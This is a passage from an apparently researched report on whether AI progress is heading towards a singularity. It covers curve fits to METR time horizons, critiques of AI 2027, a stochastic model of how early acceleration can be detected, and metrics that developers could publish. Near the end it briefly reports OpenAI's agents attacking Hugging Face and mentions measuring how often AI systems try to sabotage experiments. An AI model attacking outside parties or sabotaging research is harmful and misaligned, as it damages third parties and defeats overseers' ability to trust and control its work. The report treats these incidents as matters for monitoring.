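In his model, the economy uses labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which keeps improving. The outcome depends on how easily information capital can replace labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, information capital takes over production, and because the economy also produces information capital, growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

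The singularity Nordhaus describes has no vertical asymptote, because output in his equation is roughly the exponential of an exponential. For his tests, he used a practical threshold of 20% economic growth a year.

He ran six tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates three of them every month, as part of a set of 12 indicators. The last column shows its ratings as of 1 July 2026.

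| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | ambiguous, close to 1 | not tracked |
| faster productivity growth | negative, peaked in the 1950s | neutral |
| rising share of income going to capital | positive | strong evidence |
| capital growing ever faster relative to output | negative | not tracked |
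| rising share of information capital | positive | mild or strong, depending on the series |
| fast productivity growth that official data miss | negative | not tracked |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends to estimate when each would reach 80%, the capital share at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, which would bring it to 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. But extending past trends leaves out the acceleration he was testing for, so these dates are better read as late estimates than as central ones.

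The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates two of the 12 indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees no decisive evidence. It calls the evidence strong if an indicator's latest value is in the top 5% of the range expected had the indicator stayed near its 2010 level. A series that continues an old upward trend can therefore be rated strong. Capital's share of income is one such series, so its rating is evidence of a persistent trend, not of acceleration.

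The lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because it disagrees with him about how the ratio of capital to output would change. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The lab expects each unit of capital to produce more and more once growth depends mainly on capital, so the ratio would eventually fall.

The productivity result could change soonest. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, estimated that US productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, but he said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the recent rise with 2009, when productivity went up because labour fell faster than output. In the 1990s boom, output itself accelerated. The lab's tracker shows no break in labour productivity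 so far.

### Hyperbolas and S-curves for METR's horizons

Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the forum post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted K/(t* − t)^q to time horizons for several values of q. It reported that even the plain hyperbola (q = 1) had a third of the exponential's squared error.

A reader found the mistake by checking the published code. The author had fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and compared all the errors on the raw scale. When the reader fitted both to raw values, the exponential had the lower error, 0.107 compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author agreed and added a correction at the top of the post.

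The fitted curves are still useful because they made predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, too late to influence the fits. The last column is calculated from the post's dates and the reader's formula for the exponential, counting a month of work as 167 hours.

| Curve | Exponent p | Date of infinity | Predicted horizon for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hyperbola, q = 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 | none, the date had passed |
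| hyperbola, q = 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 6.4 hours |
| hyperbola, q = 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 5.0 hours |
| exponential | 1 | never | 3.9 hours |

On the same set of tasks, METR measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval rules out the first curve but none of the others. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026) says it is unclear whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a range that covers all three remaining predictions.

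The second date, in May 2026, has also passed without any sign that AI systems can do tasks of unlimited length. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 and its 16-hour limit make it hard to test the remaining curves much further.

The same kind of comparison can favor an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the raw horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues say the two errors are not directly comparable. They also measured the errors on the same 15 models they used for the fit.

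Their curve has its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 138 minutes on the old tasks, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is below about twice that, or 4.6 hours. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in their data, and METR's central estimate for it was already slightly above 4.6 hours. By May 2026, the strongest models had reached METR's 16-hour limit.

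Ge and colleagues used the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a forecast of their own. Their second model shows this better. It treats an AI system's capability as the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason at length, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing almost exponentially until the last one flattens. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. If this model is right, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving, and the fit can't predict whether they will.

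*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares the rival curves more carefully. It uses results on individual tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability together. Four trends in ability fitted about equally well when tested on results left out of the fit one at a time.

| Trend | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
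| exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| flexible power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| steadily accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The author also fitted a curve with a singularity, starting with a probability distribution over its date and updating that distribution with the data. The distribution barely changed, so anyone who reports a date for an infinite horizon from these results is mostly reporting their starting assumptions.

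### Counting papers and systems

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted curves to five indirect measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys; the time between major releases; the share of code written by the Copilot assistant; and the yearly number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. The post is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but its method exposes a real problem.

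Pedersen fitted k/(t* − t) + c to each series, first with one date t* shared by all five. The best-fitting date was always the latest one the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant date is almost a straight line over the data, and a straight line described most of the series best. An analyst who overlooked this could have reported the search limit as the date of the singularity.

Pedersen then looked for series whose fit got better up to some date and worse after it. Only the count of papers passed, with a date in 2034, so without that series there was no date. The Copilot series had two data points, and a hyperbola has two adjustable numbers once the date is fixed, so it could fit those points perfectly for any date. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, correcting them did not change the date.

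Pedersen concludes that human attention is heading for a singularity while the machines improve steadily. The test doesn't show this, because Pedersen never compared the hyperbola with an exponential. An exponential also curves upwards, and a hyperbola with a finite singularity date t* will approximate it. The second derivative divided by the first is b for an exponential that grows at rate b, and 2/(t* − t) for this hyperbola. These ratios are equal when t* − t = 2/b. A count of papers that doubled every two years, with no singularity, would therefore give a best-fitting singularity date about six years after the middle of the data.

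In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) make the opposite forecast. They counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 (60 data points) and modeled the total as the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of AI research. The third curve is steepest in mid-2024 and flattens between 2035 and 2040, so they conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. As a check, they fitted a single S-curve to 16 yearly totals of AI papers, and it was also steepest around 2024.

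Both midpoints lie after the last data point, so the data don't cover the part of the curve needed to pin down the ceiling. A small change in the recent counts could greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Jin and colleagues also compared their model with rivals on the same 60 points, using AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better, and differences below about 2 mean little. Their model scored 168.6 for the total number of systems and a single exponential 443.7. But a log-periodic power law, the same kind of wavy curve with a critical date that Johansen and Sornette used, scored 168.9. The data clearly reject the exponential, but they can't choose between saturation and a curve with a critical date. (The three-wave model does win clearly for systems from universities.)

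It is too early to say whether new systems are appearing more slowly, as the model predicts. With the fitted parameters, in 2026 the number added per year would be only 3% below its peak, and in 2030 about a third below. A count of systems is also a poor measure of what they can do. Growth in Epoch AI's index of capabilities sped up in 2024, the year of the model's turning point.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

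*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied partly on another way of extending METR's trend. The group forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In one method, the group gave some probability to exponential growth of the time horizon and some to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

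If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next ones take 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and the series adds up to

4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite at month 40. After n doublings, the time left is 40 × 0.9^n months, so the remaining time shrinks by 10% with each doubling of the horizon. That makes the curve a hyperbola with q = 6.6, or p = 1.15. The assumption is the power law from the first section with its date fixed in advance, although it sounds like a mild adjustment to an exponential.

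The critics' main objection was that the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast. Under these assumptions, a horizon of 4 hours grows to a month of work in 17 months, and one of 15 milliseconds, about a million times shorter, does so in 37 months. One of the forecasters agreed that this result was probably wrong. They had chosen the chance of strong acceleration with current horizons in mind, and would have set it much lower for a system that could barely do anything.

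The blogger titotal, who wrote the most detailed critique, also objected that the model was too complicated for the evidence behind it. Even its "exponential" version was super-exponential, because a separate part of the model let AI speed up AI research. The forecasters agreed that they should have made this clearer, but defended including a best guess for every factor that affects the forecast. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they added that they were already restructuring the model and had used some of the criticisms.

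The 10% itself can be tested with the procedure described above. Suppose that we fit the curve through METR's current values for GPT-4 (3.5 minutes in March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes in February 2025), both of which came out before the forecast, and use it to predict Opus 4.5:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Predicted horizon for Opus 4.5 | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 178 minutes | never |
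| 5% | 214 minutes | mid-2033 |
| 10% | 276 minutes | October 2028 |
| 15% | 409 minutes | March 2027 |

METR's central estimate was 320 minutes, which best fits a shrinkage between 10% and 15%. But its interval of 170 to 729 minutes includes every row, even the first. An exponential that sped up once in 2024 would also explain the faster later doublings, and it has no singularity. This test therefore supports only an asymptote date of 2027 or later, with no upper limit.

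AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December 2025. It still allows doublings to get easier or harder by a constant factor, but measures them in effective compute instead of calendar time. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the first doubling of the horizon takes 4 months, during which compute rises by a third of an order of magnitude. If each later doubling needs 10% less growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude, all the doublings together need 3.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,200. At the same pace, the horizon again becomes infinite at month 40. If compute grows half as fast, this takes 80 months, and if AI speeds up its own development, less than 40.

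In this example, the horizon has a singularity even though effective compute grows only exponentially. The two measures are not similar in Ord's sense, because the formula that links them goes to infinity at a finite level of compute. If the factor is 1, so that every doubling needs the same increase in compute, the horizon is proportional to a power of effective compute and the two measures are similar.

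## How early accelerating growth can be told from steady growth

Several of the curves in the previous section fitted their data about equally well but gave completely different forecasts. More data would help, but no finite record can show whether growth has a singularity unless the analyst also assumes a curve, because the blow-up condition depends on every level of A up to infinity.

Take again Ord's example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on. A smooth version of this path follows the growth law

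dA/dt = A √(0.2 ln A)

for A above 1. At any level, an analyst can measure the local exponent, which is the percentage by which the speed of growth rises for each 1% rise in A. Here it equals 1 + 1/(2 ln A). That is 1.22 when A is 10, 1.07 when A is 1,000 and 1.04 when A is a million. The exponent stays above 1 at every level, and there is still no singularity, because it sinks towards 1 too quickly.

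An analyst who assumed a power law would still keep predicting a date when the measure reaches infinity. In this example, the predicted wait always equals the time that has already passed. In month 7 the analyst would predict month 14, and in month 14 the analyst would predict month 28.

Ord therefore counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how far generation times can fall and at how the exponent has been changing, which points to the correct outcome in this case. He adds that all these models are extremely sensitive near the borderline, and that measurements of AI capability are rough.

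An analyst who assumes a particular mathematical form for the growth can work out how long a record is needed to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth.

### Improvements that arrive at random

Li and colleagues study this with a random version of the feedback law for AI research. Progress comes in separate improvements, each of which multiplies capability A by 1 + h. The model repeats three steps:

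1. At capability A, improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where ε is again the amount by which the exponent p exceeds 1.
2. The wait for the next improvement is random and has no memory, so a long lull doesn't make an improvement more likely tomorrow.
3. When the improvement comes, A rises by the factor 1 + h, the arrival rate rises by the factor (1 + h)^ε, and a new wait begins.

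Suppose that each improvement doubles A and that ε = 0.39, as in the earlier illustrations. If the first wait is 4.5 months on average, the next ones average 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, and the averages add up to 19 months. But the actual waits are random, so the singularity can come earlier or later than that, and its date has a probability distribution instead of the single value t*.

In this model, the singularity is certain if the returns ratio r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, regardless of randomness or the mix of improvement sizes. The size of the improvements does affect how widely the possible dates are spread. Every row in the table below starts with the same growth rate, equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

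| Each improvement raises A by | Average date of the singularity | 90% range | Chance of a singularity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | about 1 in 9 trillion |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Hundreds of short waits average out, whereas a handful of long ones do not. The ranges are also lopsided. One slow improvement at the start is enough to delay everything, but an early singularity takes several quick improvements in a row. (The last column depends partly on how one matches the starting growth rates.)

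### Why the forecast does not sharpen

The uncertainty in the estimated date of the singularity shrinks as that date approaches, but it stays the same as a proportion of the time left.

Each doubling in the example shortens all later waits by 24% on average and changes nothing else, so the rest of the process is the original sped up. The time left therefore always averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When doublings take 4.5 months, this gives the 9.7 to 31.9 months in the table. Once they take one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months, and its top is still more than three times its bottom.

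This holds even for a forecaster who knows every parameter exactly, because the uncertainty comes from waits that haven't happened yet. The effect depends on the size of the improvements. If they are 1% each, the range is only about 7% either side of the average.

Li and colleagues suggest that anyone planning a response watch the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. Suppose a safety measure takes twelve months to put in place and must be ready before the singularity with 95% probability. If each improvement is a doubling, work has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late to reach that probability.

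The model also gives reason to doubt one possible early signal, the shortening waves that Johansen and Sornette fitted to population and share prices. Equal-sized improvements produce such waves when many histories are averaged, with time counted back from each one's singularity. But the waves are only about three parts in a quadrillion of the average rate if each improvement doubles the rate of progress, and they reach 11% only if each makes progress ten times faster.

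### A test that favours the observer

Li and colleagues then ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell steady growth from accelerating growth. Under steady growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, so A grows exponentially. Under accelerating growth, each improvement, including the first, raises the arrival rate by the same percentage.

The table is for an ideal observer who sees each improvement and the exact time it arrives, and who knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be if it exists. After a number of improvements chosen in advance, the observer decides once whether growth is steady or accelerating. The table gives the smallest number of improvements that keeps the chance of error at or below 5% in either case. The times are calculated for accelerating growth, again with ε = 0.39.

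| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in A by then | Average time to the decision | Average time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4–6.9) |
| doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9–2.8) |
| tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1–0.6) |

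When each observation is a 1% improvement, the observer can tell accelerating growth from steady growth while progress is only 66% faster than at the start and most of the expected time remains. When each observation is a doubling, nine are enough, but by then progress is eleven times faster than at the start and less than a tenth of the expected time remains.

### How the evidence adds up

The number of improvements needed follows what Li and colleagues call a cube-root law, because early waits carry almost no information. After ten improvements of 1%, the arrival rate is only 4% higher than at the start, and random variation hides a difference that small. After a hundred, it is 47% higher, and each wait provides much more information.

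Let ℓ = ε ln(1 + h), the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements that logarithm has risen by kℓ, and the evidence in the next wait is roughly (kℓ)²/2. Adding this up over n waits gives about

ℓ²n³/6

A record twice as long therefore holds eight times as much evidence. A reliable decision needs a fixed total, so n has to grow as ℓ^(−2/3). For a 5% error rate and small ℓ, the number needed is

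n ≈ 3.19/ℓ^(2/3)

For 1% improvements, ℓ is 0.0039 and the formula gives 129, against the exact answer of 130.

Multiplying n by ℓ gives the total rise in the logarithm of the rate by the time of the decision, about 3.19 ℓ^(1/3). If improvements were an eighth as large, the observer would need four times as many of them, but the total rise would be only half as large. Smaller improvements therefore bring the decision forward, though slowly.

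If the observer doesn't know the starting rate, Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that the test would need about 1.59 times as many improvements when ℓ is small. For 1% improvements, that would be about 207, which would delay the decision from 6.6 months to about 9 and leave 7.5 months afterward instead of 10.

No fixed number of improvements is enough to detect an acceleration of unknown strength, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady growth. The observer therefore has to choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting.

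The 5% chance of a false alarm also applies to a single decision. A regulator would more likely want an alarm that could go off at any time, and testing again after every improvement raises the chance of a false alarm. A regulator also doesn't know when acceleration began, whereas in the test it begins at the start of the record.

### When r may be close to 1

We can't tell from most published estimates of r how far r is above 1. If r exceeds 1, the wait for the singularity is certain to be finite, but its average over the possible values of r can be infinite.

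In the continuous model, the wait is inversely proportional to ε. It was 16.65 months in the earlier illustration, where ε = 0.39, and would be about 14 years for ε = 0.039 and about 139 years for ε = 0.0039. If small values of ε are all about equally plausible, the average wait is infinite. This is because ε is half as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.02 and 0.04, but the wait is twice as long, so the two ranges add the same amount to the average. The range from 0.005 to 0.01 adds that amount again, as does each of the infinitely many further halvings before ε reaches zero.

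Li and colleagues work this out for a distribution of r that matches one published 90% range, 0.73 to 2.09. Under this distribution, r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. For large t, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7/t, which is still 0.7% at a century. This long tail comes from uncertainty about r, since random arrivals alone would make such waits extremely rare.

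They chose the distribution for illustration, and evidence that ruled out values of r near 1 would make the average finite. Without such evidence, a forecaster should report a median and a range instead of an "expected date" calculated as an average, because that average is not finite.

Weak acceleration is also slow to detect. With 1% improvements and ε = 0.039 (r ≈ 1.04), the cube-root law implies that detection takes about 600 improvements. Even the ideal observer would wait nearly three years for them, though about eleven years would then remain before the singularity.

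### What a real observer sees

Li and colleagues present all their dates as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. Their model has a constant exponent and no setbacks, and it leaves out limits on computing power and data as well as delays in deploying improvements. Any fixed delay would remove the singularity. The warning time also depends heavily on the size h, which has no direct counterpart in the data.

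No real monitor detects every improvement either, and it's hard to say what counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues give the example of 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, that OpenAI released in October 2026. The manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, and the maintainers withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The number of new ideas could be 722, 719, 372 or much smaller.

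However, other handicaps may matter more than not seeing the individual improvements. Suppose that improvements are 1% each but the observer learns only how long A took to double twice. This takes 9 months on average under steady growth and about 7 under acceleration. In a rough calculation with the same model, this observer decides wrongly about 7% of the time, only slightly more often than the 5% for an observer who sees everything.

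But this requires knowing when A had quadrupled, and existing measures aren't precise enough. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the factor-of-two uncertainty in time horizons shifts the apparent timing by 4.5 months, more than the two-month difference the observer is looking for.

Deliberate pauses also look like slower arrivals to an outside observer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, computing power moved to other models and made up for about 85% of the drop, so tracking only Astra would have greatly overstated the slowdown.

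### What developers could measure

Outsiders can run benchmarks, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. Ord's proposal that developers report their generation times would supply some of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 other metrics. (Their paper is not the one that supplied the estimates of λ and β used above.) Six of the metrics bear most directly on acceleration:

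| Metric | What it could show | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | whether AI could do the research | more tests outside software engineering |
| humans, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | whether people still add something | a wider range of tasks |
| yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | the pace of progress itself | calculation from existing data |
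| how researchers divide their time | which work has passed to AI | time-tracking software that respects privacy |
| how computing power is divided among activities | a shift towards running AI systems internally | a way to classify its use |
| computing power's share of research spending | whether machines are replacing labour | companies would have to calculate and report it |

Most of the other eight concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments and how many defects human reviewers miss.

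The third metric is the closest to A in the feedback laws, and combining it with the metrics that track research input would give better estimates of r. However, a yearly figure is too infrequent for the fastest scenarios. It would give only one reading before the singularity in the illustration where that comes after 16.65 months.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since none tracks automation perfectly. They suggest reporting some of the more sensitive ones to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

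They also propose regular staff surveys, which are inexpensive but produce results that are hard to trust. METR (2026) reviewed the case about AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. Monitoring for acceleration only after full automation could therefore start too late.

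### What developers publish now

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that the present evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI's September 2026 post, which Fortune (2026) called "unusually granular", is one of the most detailed. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than people. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a great deal as well.

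Usage figures like these can rise greatly without a matching rise in research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its coding agent in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but nobody claims that research became 56 times faster.

Anthropic's best-known figure has the same weakness. Claude writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human code review has become the constraint.

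Success and intervention rates are more informative than token counts because they show whether people are still needed to complete the loop. OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often between January and July 2026, but that over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. A steady fall in that share, especially on longer tasks, would suggest that the loop is closing. However, these figures rely on an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded, and they leave out uncertain cases.

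OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Li and colleagues' test would need a dated list of improvements and their sizes, which OpenAI's post doesn't contain. A developer could build a rough version by logging each change it adopts in its main training runs and the measured gain in efficiency. This log would also give the first direct evidence of whether improvements are typically closer to 1% or to a doubling, and therefore of how much warning to expect.
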